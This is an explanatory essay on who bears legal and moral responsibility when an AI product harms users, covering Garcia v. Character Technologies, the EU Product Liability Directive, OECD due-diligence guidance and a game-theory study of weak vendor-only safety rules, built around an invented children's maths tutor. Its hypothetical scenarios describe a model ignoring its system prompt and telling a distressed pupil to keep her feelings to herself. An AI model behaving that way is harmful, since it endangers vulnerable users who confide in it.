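In a 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a lawsuit about a chatbot, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida described two situations in which the maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product. In the first, the component itself was defective and caused the harm. In the second, the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration created the defect that caused the harm.

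A company that makes a sound electric motor isn't liable merely because a toy manufacturer puts it in a toy where it overheats. The motor company might be liable if its engineers designed the toy's casing, but ordinary cooperation isn't enough. The order cites an earlier case in which a company designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. That didn't count as substantial participation, because most components are made to work in a particular finished product.

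By this standard, a developer has probably not participated enough if it published a general guide to writing prompts for tutors, but it might have if its engineers spent three months writing a tutor's system prompt and choosing its filters.

Suppliers can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. They often can't reach the people who use the finished product, so many states let them rely on a knowledgeable company between them and those users. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty by warning its buyer, or in some cases by selling to a buyer that already knows the danger. But the supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to protect people further down the supply chain.

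A developer could therefore warn the tutoring company that the model often misses signs of distress in long conversations, and expect the company to add a filter. That expectation would be less reasonable if the developer knew the company had ignored its last three warnings. A warning that says only that AI can make mistakes is probably too vague to help anyone. Even a good warning may not excuse the developer for a defect it could easily have fixed.

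### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google.

Google didn't run the app, but the founders had developed the language model LaMDA while working at Google. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built there. Google later supplied Character Technologies with cloud services and specialised chips. In August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

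On May 21, 2025, the court allowed most of the lawsuit to continue, including the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. At this stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a claim. The court therefore decided that Google could be liable if Garcia proved her case, but made no finding about what Google had done.

The court distinguished ideas from components. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. She also alleged that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips and cloud services, and the court accepted this as support for substantial participation. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which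 led Sewell to read too much into its words.

Character Technologies argued that product liability didn't apply because its app was a service. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This distinction could help developers, since a model mostly supplies a tutor's words, while the vendor builds the login page and the alert button. But the court counted the chatbots' human mannerisms as part of the design, so a developer can't assume that everything its model writes is exempt from product liability.

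Garcia's lawyer called the component ruling "historic" in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A Google spokesperson replied that the companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not made any component of the app. The Bloomberg Government commentary *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* called the court's ruling "a complete game-changer".

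That seems too strong for a developer that only sells access to its model. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes the "complex history" between Google and Character AI, in which Google employed the founders before and after they built the app. A developer that has never spoken to the tutoring company has participated far less in its product. But nobody would dispute that the developer's model is a component of the tutor, while Garcia still had to prove, among other things, that Google had supplied a component of the app.

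No higher court reviewed the order. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. The court denied permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review.

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case. No jury had decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had supplied part of it, and a trial court's order doesn't bind other courts. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) concludes that courts have not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for generative AI.

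### Cases since Garcia

Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports the closest later case, in which three teenagers sued xAI over abusive images of them that a man they knew had created. He used another company's app, which the plaintiffs say ran on xAI's model. They accuse xAI of licensing the model to app makers so that it could "outsource the liability".

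The Tennessee case was still pending in November, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026). xAI denies responsibility and says users generated the images. A ruling could establish whether a developer can be liable when it supplies only the model. But it would be an imperfect guide for schools, because someone in this case set out to do harm.

Courts have found it easier to hold the company that offers a chatbot to the public responsible than its developer. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German appeal court's decision about a medical practice whose website chatbot allegedly misrepresented its doctors. The court held the practice liable and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a third party. The same argument would probably fail for a tutoring company, though the German case concerned misleading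 advertising rather than an injury.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The new directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a pupil's laptop or in the cloud. The tutoring company is therefore the manufacturer of the tutor, and the developer is very likely the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model makes the tutor defective, an injured pupil can claim full compensation from either company without proving that anyone was careless.

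The directive covers only physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries but not for lost money. A pupil who failed an exam because an AI tutor taught fractions badly couldn't claim under the directive either.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for software they still control. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that a faulty update or a missing security update can make them liable. If a developer's March update makes its model worse at recognising distress, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the January version was safe. A tutor already on sale before the deadline stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification, which might include a change of model, can bring it under the new ones.

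The directive makes a case easier to prove. Once the pupil shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the pupil shows that her explanation is likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

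These rules don't recreate missing records, however, so a pupil whose tutor ran under zero data retention may depend entirely on the vendor's log.

It's also unclear how the directive treats bad advice. Its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that a harmful health tip about horseradish did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. A developer might argue that an AI tutor's reply is information too. The comparison seems weak, because a newspaper reproduces what a columnist wrote, while the tutor's software generates the reply itself. No court has settled the point.

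Developers of free and open-source software are exempt from liability if they supply it outside a commercial activity. A vendor that builds a commercial tutor on a model released this way is still liable for the whole product.

Member states had to put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Germany's new law takes effect on that date and expressly covers software and AI, according to Hesse's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria is late. Its government had not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4, Januschewsky reports. It is less clear how many other countries are ready. If a country misses the deadline, families generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

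The Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence and other fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps the withdrawal left, including responsibility along the AI supply chain. Members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring the rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

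### Dangerous advice and a missing safeguard

Suppose the tutoring company told the model that if a pupil seemed distressed, it should stop the lesson, urge the pupil to talk to an adult and give a helpline number. The model instead tells the girl to keep her feelings to herself, and she is in hospital that night.

In the United States, the plaintiff would have a reasonable claim that the model, as a component of the product, was itself defective. In *Garcia*, the court found that a company had a duty where it had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. A developer that allows its model to be used in products for children can foresee that an unhappy child will confide in one, and only the developer can retrain the model.

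The result would then depend heavily on what testing had shown or should have shown. The developer would have trouble defending itself if it had released the model without a warning after the model ignored such instructions in one test conversation out of 200. A negligence claim would be much weaker if the failure was extremely rare and thorough testing had missed it. Her lawyers would also have to prove that the reply contributed to what she did, which could be difficult if she was already very unwell.

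In the EU she wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law rules out that defence. That would be hard to argue here, because models ignoring their instructions is a well-known problem. The tutoring company would also be liable, even though its instructions were correct, because it sold the defective tutor.

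In the second version, the developer supplies a filter, on by default, that detects possible self-harm. The tutoring company turns it off because it keeps interrupting harmless word problems. The girl writes her message, and the tutor answers, "Let's try question 4 together".

Here the tutoring company is the obvious defendant in both the US and the EU. The model isn't necessarily defective just because a vendor removed its filter. The EU directive gives the component maker a defence if the defect results from the finished product's design, and running a children's tutor without the filter is a design decision.

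The developer is more likely to be held liable if it gave no warning about what the filter did, if its own engineer suggested turning the filter off, or if it did nothing when it could see that an account serving children had no filter. The plaintiff's lawyers might also argue that a filter essential for children shouldn't have an off switch. That argument is stronger if the developer sells a special version for schools than if it sells one model to schools, banks and novelists.

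### Who pays under an indemnity

Companies often handle these risks with an indemnity, a promise to cover another company's costs if someone sues it. The tutoring company might indemnify the developer against claims from pupils, or the developer might indemnify the tutoring company against claims over defects in the model.

Suppose a European court awards the girl €1 million and holds both companies liable. She can collect all of it from the developer. If the tutoring company had promised to indemnify the developer, the developer could then demand the €1 million from that company. But if that company had only €200,000, the developer would bear the other €800,000. An indemnity from AllHere, which made the Los Angeles chatbot, would have been worth little after AllHere went bankrupt.

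The indemnity can't take away the girl's claim, because she didn't sign it. The directive also prohibits contracts that limit a company's liability to the injured person.

In the United States, the vendor's bankruptcy can hurt the pupil more, because in many states each company pays only its own share of the damages. If a jury assigned 70% of the fault to a bankrupt vendor and 30% to the developer, the pupil might collect only $300,000 of a $1 million award. The indemnity wouldn't change that, but requiring the vendor to carry insurance could.

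### Whether monitoring increases liability

A developer's lawyers might advise it not to look too closely at how schools use its model, because if it reads conversations and finds that the tutor mishandles students' distress, it can no longer say that it didn't know. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

Recent lawsuits give developers some reason to worry. In *Garcia*, the court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, so careless or reckless ignorance isn't enough. The court inferred possible knowledge from alleged internal reports in which Google employees had studied the dangers of the company's models. If Google had done no such research, the claim would have been much weaker.

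Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm from its own products. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints rely partly on whistleblowers and other internal critics to argue that the company should have known about the dangers. In another case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

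Monitoring can also create a duty. A company that undertakes to protect people may be liable if they rely on that protection and it does the job badly. A developer that promised schools it would review every self-harm alert, then left the alerts unread for a month, might be more exposed to liability than one that had promised nothing.

Ignorance doesn't protect a company from most of the claims in this section. A company can be negligent for failing to investigate dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered. Product liability often doesn't require the company to have known about the defect. The EU's defence for undiscoverable defects depends on whether science could have revealed the defect, not on whether the developer looked for it.

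Monitoring can also provide evidence of care. In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia defamation case described by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors counted against a finding of negligence. A developer that finds a problem in how its model responds to distressed pupils can make a good case to a jury if it warns its vendors within days and fixes the model, but it is in a dangerous position if it does nothing.

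Deliberate ignorance may not protect a developer from liability, even where the law requires actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A court might well apply similar reasoning to a developer that received 20 complaints about the same tutor and told its staff to stop opening them, though states have different rules on knowledge in injury cases.

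This argument would be much harder to use against a developer that receives no text because its customer chose Amazon Bedrock. Such a developer has no specific suspicion that it is choosing not to check, and the arrangement legitimately protects pupils' privacy. She would have to rely on what the developer should have learned in other ways, such as by testing the model before release or answering vendors' complaints.

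## How far should a developer's responsibility reach?

People disagree mainly about whether a developer's responsibility for what happens in schools that use its model should stop at what it already knows and controls, or whether it should also have to find out more and use its influence over the companies that buy from it. There are good reasons to extend its responsibility beyond what it already knows, but they don't establish exactly how far.

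### Each company answers for its own role

The software industry's position is that "responsibilities should fit the role of the company", as BSA, a trade association for business software companies, puts it in its policy paper *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*.

The argument starts from what each company knows. A developer knows how it designed and trained its model, but generally not how other companies use it. A company that builds the model into a product knows what it changed. The organisation that uses the product can arrange human oversight, hear complaints and see whether people use it as intended. In the invented maths tutor case, the developer would test and document the model, the tutoring company would write the system prompt and choose the filters, and the district would supervise the pupils.

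Limiting a developer's responsibility to what it can control makes sense up to a point, because a duty that a company can't carry out protects nobody. If a law required developers to ensure that teachers read essays before saving the marks an AI proposes, a developer could do little except add a sentence to its terms of service.

But BSA treats each company's knowledge as fixed by its role, when that knowledge depends partly on the company's choices. A developer could ask every vendor whether its product is for children, or require vendors to report serious incidents, but it has a reason not to do either if its duties cover only what it knows.

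BSA also compares its approach to privacy law, which separates the company that decides how to use personal data from the company that processes it on the first company's instructions. The comparison only partly fits, because a developer has much more power over its customer than an ordinary data processor has. The developer processes pupils' messages for the tutoring company, but it also writes usage rules that the tutoring company must follow and decides when to retrain or retire the model.

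### The developer can fix a fault for everyone

*Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, summarises public comments on who should be accountable. Some commenters favoured holding the developer accountable because it makes critical early decisions, knows things about the model that nobody else does, and may be best placed to manage certain risks.

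A developer can also fix a problem once for many products. Suppose 200 vendors build school products on a model that often misses signs of distress. If each vendor has to write its own filter, some of the filters will be bad. The developer could instead retrain the model and improve every product that moved to the new version, including those of vendors that had never noticed the problem.

Others told NTIA the opposite. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on the organisations that deploy an algorithm, because they "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable and should share information. Developers would explain what the model is for, and deployers would report back on its actual effects.

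A developer can take on many duties without monitoring every conversation pupils have with its model. It can test the model on invented messages from distressed pupils, ask a vendor how many alerts its filter raised, and investigate a complaint using one transcript with the name removed. Parents might worry that a developer with more responsibility will want to read more of what their children write, which is a good objection to monitoring every conversation.

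If someone needs to follow one child's messages over time, the vendor can do that from its own records. Having the developer read them too would add a privacy risk and probably not much protection.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any of them to account, even if somebody clearly should have prevented it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote about this "problem of many hands" in computing in 1996. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result in AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which records are poor and each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes cases within companies where teams and managers share responsibility until nobody is answerable, so naming "the developer" may not be enough to identify who should act.

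For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but tended to think that preventing it was somebody else's job, usually at another point in the supply chain.

People who made general tools thought they couldn't control the harm because the tools were too general. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines and can't stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation demos from existing components didn't take full responsibility for the framework he had used, and thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead closer to the end user, whose company built virtual-reality services for defence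 clients, was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers.

Keeping track of what clients do gets harder as their number grows. One user researcher knew all of his team's current clients but expected to lose track of what they did once there were 10,000. A developer that sells access through an API has this problem from the start.

The interviews also suggest what gets people to look further. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported that a customer was using its software unethically, and an interviewee thought it did so because of the effect on profits. Another interviewee wanted to be told where the software was used and for what purpose.

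Widder and Nafus recruited partly through people they knew and finished before ChatGPT was released, so their study doesn't establish how common these attitudes are at today's largest developers. It is better evidence of how gaps in responsibility arise. If everyone answers only for their own component, nobody answers for how the components combine, such as when a district's word limit cuts off the helpline number that the vendor asked for. This is a serious problem for the role-based position, which would turn the engineers' existing attitude into policy.

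### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, deal with this by extending a company's responsibility to some harm done by its business partners. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applies a closely aligned approach to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. What a company should do depends on how it is involved:

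- It *causes* harm if its own activities produce the harm. It should stop and put things right.
- It *contributes* if its activities produce the harm together with those of others, or if they substantially help or encourage another company to do it. It should stop contributing, remedy its share and use its leverage, meaning its influence over the other company, to reduce the remaining risk.
- It is *directly linked* if the harm is connected to its products or services through a business partner but it neither caused nor contributed to it. It should use its leverage, and build more if it has too little.

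Foreseeability helps distinguish contribution from linkage. In one of the OECD's examples, a company sells software that monitors workers' behaviour to an employer with a record of unlawful union busting, and the employer uses it to identify and dismiss organisers. The seller contributed to this harm. But if it supplies the same software to a university for a productivity study, and the university secretly uses it to monitor its own staff, the seller didn't contribute, because it had no particular reason to expect that use.

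Now suppose the tutoring company turned off the developer's self-harm filter, the girl wrote her message, and the reply, "Let's try question 4 together", made things worse. The tutoring company caused the harm or contributed to it. The developer is directly linked to the harm because its model wrote the reply, and it should press the company to turn the filter back on. If the developer had known for months that this company served children without a filter and had kept selling to it, the developer could have gone from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. The OECD says explicitly that a company's involvement can change in this way when it does nothing.

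If the filter was on and the model ignored a correct instruction to give her a helpline number, the developer probably contributed from the start, because its own product failed in a foreseeable situation.

This approach depends on the developer's leverage, not on a contract with the district, and that leverage weakens with every intermediary. The OECD suggests that developers set up ways to communicate with resellers, give them criteria for flagging risky sales, and investigate flagged sales before approving them. Its examples of potentially high-risk uses include exam scoring and mental health advice or companionship for minors. After a resale, a developer may still be able to withhold updates, support or access to its servers.

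A developer with thousands of vendors can't examine them all equally. It should start with the most significant risks, judged by how likely the harm is, how serious it is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. The OECD's example of irreversible harm is a chatbot that recommends self-harm. A small vendor whose AI tutor responds badly to distressed students could therefore deserve attention before a large one whose tutor makes mistakes with fractions.

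The guidance is voluntary, although the OECD says all of its members, 17 other governments and the EU back it. People can take complaints to National Contact Points, which are government offices that promote the OECD's rules for multinational companies, but these offices aren't courts. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, was disappointed that the guidance doesn't identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment, but still considers it useful. For a district, the bigger difficulty may be that a contribution has to be "substantial", and people can easily disagree about what that means.

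### When a school system disagrees with the developer

A developer that uses its leverage in another country may overrule that country's schools. An elected education minister answers to voters, while an AI company in San Francisco doesn't. This objection is strong when the disagreement is about education. If a ministry wants pupils to learn long division by a particular method, the developer's opinion of the method shouldn't matter.

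The argument for deferring to a ministry is much weaker if the ministry wants the tutor to report pupils who criticise the government. A developer can refuse to help with that without taking control of the country's schools. The OECD recommends that companies state their human rights commitments clearly, negotiate over conflicts with local law before deployment, and consider staying out or withdrawing if they can't respect those rights.

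A harder case would be a ministry with too few teachers that wants AI to assign 12-year-olds to secondary schools without human review. This might be legal and popular, but the developer might require a person to review every decision, as Anthropic does for admissions. If the developer explains this before the ministry signs, the ministry can look for another supplier or run a downloadable model itself. Adding the requirement when a million pupils already depend on the model is much closer to overruling the ministry. Even early notice is of limited help, because few companies make the most capable models.

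Cutting off access also harms pupils, some of whom may have no other tutor. The OECD therefore treats ending a business relationship as a last resort, for when attempts to reduce the harm have failed, when the company sees no feasible way to reduce it, or when the harm is very severe. It prefers that a company stay if there is a realistic prospect of improvement. That is good advice for a tutor that teaches fractions badly, but if a tutor is encouraging children to hurt themselves, the developer shouldn't leave it running while the vendor works on a plan.

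### What happens when only the vendor has a safety duty

It may seem simplest to regulate the vendor, which knows its pupils and controls the product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to study how a developer might respond. Their model has five steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the vendor or both.
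2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings its model to some level of safety, or drops out.
4. The vendor sees that level and can raise it, or drop out.
5. The companies share the revenue. If either dropped out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, a safer product earns more money, and each additional improvement in safety costs more than the last. Let β₀ be the level of safety the developer reaches, β₁ the final level, and δ the developer's share of the revenue. With the other constants set to 1, as in several of the paper's examples, the profits are

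developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

vendor: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company keeps improving safety until the next improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each stops after adding 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the vendor to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the product had already reached without the rule. The developer now knows that the vendor must reach 0.49 whatever the developer does. If the developer adds nothing, the vendor must add all 0.49, which costs 0.240. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in the market. The developer earns slightly less revenue but saves its entire safety cost, so it adds nothing, and the final product is a little less safe than it was without the rule.

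The paper's formulas give these results for an equal split:

| Rule | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Vendor must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Vendor must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and vendor 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a lower requirement can reduce safety more. With an equal split, any vendor-only minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by almost a quarter at worst. Below 0.375, the developer earns more if it keeps investing as before. Above 0.5, the rule improves safety, but the vendor pays for most of it and makes no profit.

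Laufer and colleagues prove that every simple game of this kind, if both companies get a share of the revenue, has some weak vendor-only rule that backfires. The larger the developer's share, the wider the range of rules that backfire. They also simulated a developer with three vendors in different markets, where the vendors' products varied in performance as well as safety. A vendor-only rule reduced safety in two of the markets, while a rule for both the developer and the vendors avoided this.

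The last row of the table shows that stronger rules on both sides can help everyone, with safety doubling and both companies earning a third more. The companies couldn't achieve this through a voluntary agreement, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the vendor would make more money by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised. The developer would expect this and invest less. A rule that binds both companies lets each rely on the other.

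How much of this applies to schools depends on two assumptions Laufer and colleagues make. The first is that customers pay more for a safer product. If districts can't tell a safe AI tutor from an unsafe one, neither company has much reason to invest in safety without a rule, so a weak rule has less voluntary investment to reduce. The second is that the vendor can replace whatever safety work the developer leaves out. A tutoring company can add a filter, but it can't fully make up for a model that responds badly to distressed children.

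If one country regulated AI tutors, a large developer probably wouldn't make its whole model less safe, because banks and hospitals use it too. But it might well drop work that matters only to schools, such as testing how the model talks to 13-year-olds.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer cautions that the model doesn't measure the effects of any existing law or show which is better among tools such as audits and liability. The model gives good reason to be suspicious of rules that apply only to vendors, but it can't predict whether a particular rule would backfire.

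Heavy duties on vendors also favour large ones. If compliance cost $100,000 a year, a vendor with 20,000 pupils would pay $5 per pupil, and one with 2 million would pay 5 cents. The OECD recommends making due diligence proportionate to a company's size and having larger companies help smaller ones. This works for paperwork, but a 13-year-old using an AI tutor needs the same protection whatever the size of the company that supplies it.

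The developer could reduce the cost by doing shared work once, such as testing a self-harm filter that every vendor can use. But this could give it more power over the vendors. Some developers sell their own education products, so they might be judging a competitor when they decide whether a vendor's safeguards are good enough.

### Companies that modify the model

A vendor can make a model less safe, sometimes by accident, although Laufer and colleagues assume it can only make the model safer. One way this can happen is through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A tutoring company that fine-tuned a model on cheerful maths lessons might therefore make it worse at responding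 to an unhappy pupil.

There is a good argument for giving some duties to companies that modify models, because the original developer can't predict every modification, and rules that apply only to the developer won't help much if another company undoes the developer's work. But the company that made the change may not know enough about the original model to notice what it has broken, so it also needs information from the developer.

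One practical argument against regulating those who modify AI models is that there are many of them, ranging from individuals to multinationals. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Another argument is that regulation tends to weigh more heavily on small companies. But if the original developer were responsible for every modification, it might forbid useful ones. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that verified examples of modifications causing harm are surprisingly scarce.

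They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and a legal duty on original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They would regulate companies that modify models only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Many of their examples involve weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images, so most AI tutors might fall below their threshold. But the company that modifies a tutor is the first to know about the change and can test the new version before any pupil uses it.

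### A rule with graduated duties

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped fund, proposes allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The organisation that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. A broader version would increase developers' duties according to how much they know about the use, how much they control, how easily they could foresee harm, how much they profit and how vulnerable the users are.

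The table applies this rule to five invented cases. Each factor gets a rough score from 0 (low) to 2 (high).

| Case | Knowledge | Control | Foreseeability | Profit | Vulnerability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer builds a national tutor with a ministry | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Vendor's maths tutor on the developer's own API | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| The same tutor on a cloud platform that sends the developer no text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
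| Ministry runs a free downloaded model for pupils | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Vendor's accounting assistant for adults on the developer's own API | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The rule works well when the factors all support the same conclusion. A developer that designs a national tutor with a ministry knows that children will use it, controls much of the product and gets paid for it, so it should have heavy duties.

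When the factors conflict, the result depends on whether their scores are added or multiplied. Adding them gives the developer substantial duties for the tutor on the cloud platform, while multiplying them gives it none, because its knowledge score is 0. Scoring the factors therefore doesn't settle the original disagreement, since people who think a company can't be responsible for what it doesn't know would multiply, and people who think children's vulnerability can make up for missing knowledge would add.

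Adding is flawed too, because it gives the downloaded children's tutor and the adults' accounting assistant the same total, though they need very different precautions. A single total also doesn't show that the developer of the downloaded model can do a lot before release but almost nothing afterwards.

It's also unclear what should count as knowledge. If only actual knowledge counts, developers benefit from not looking. If the rule also covers what a developer could have found out, someone has to judge whether the developer had a good reason not to look, such as protecting pupils' privacy.

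Control is ambiguous too. A developer may be able to stop a harm by shutting down a tutor in all 40 schools, but have very little power to correct the problem because it cannot change the tutor's system prompt.

Profit may be the least useful factor, because it is more relevant to what a developer can afford than to what pupils deserve. Suppose the tutoring company pays the developer 50 cents per pupil each year, or $10,000 for 20,000 pupils. A $15,000 audit would cost more than the developer earns from that customer, but would be trivial next to its total revenue. If profit counted heavily, a developer that gave its model away to schools in a poor country would also owe those pupils less than it owed paying customers.

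The rule also doesn't settle how quickly duties should grow. A developer that gets one complaint about a tutor may reasonably ask the vendor to look into it, but one that gets 20 and keeps selling as before has probably started contributing to the harm. The OECD sets no threshold for this, and any number would be hard to defend, since a single report of a tutor encouraging self-harm should count for more than 20 reports of mistakes with fractions.

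A developer can take on more duties without the vendor having fewer. The OECD says that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others". But if the developer, the cloud platform, the tutoring company and the district all have a moderate duty to respond to the girl's message, each may assume that another will phone her parents, so someone still has to decide whose job that is.
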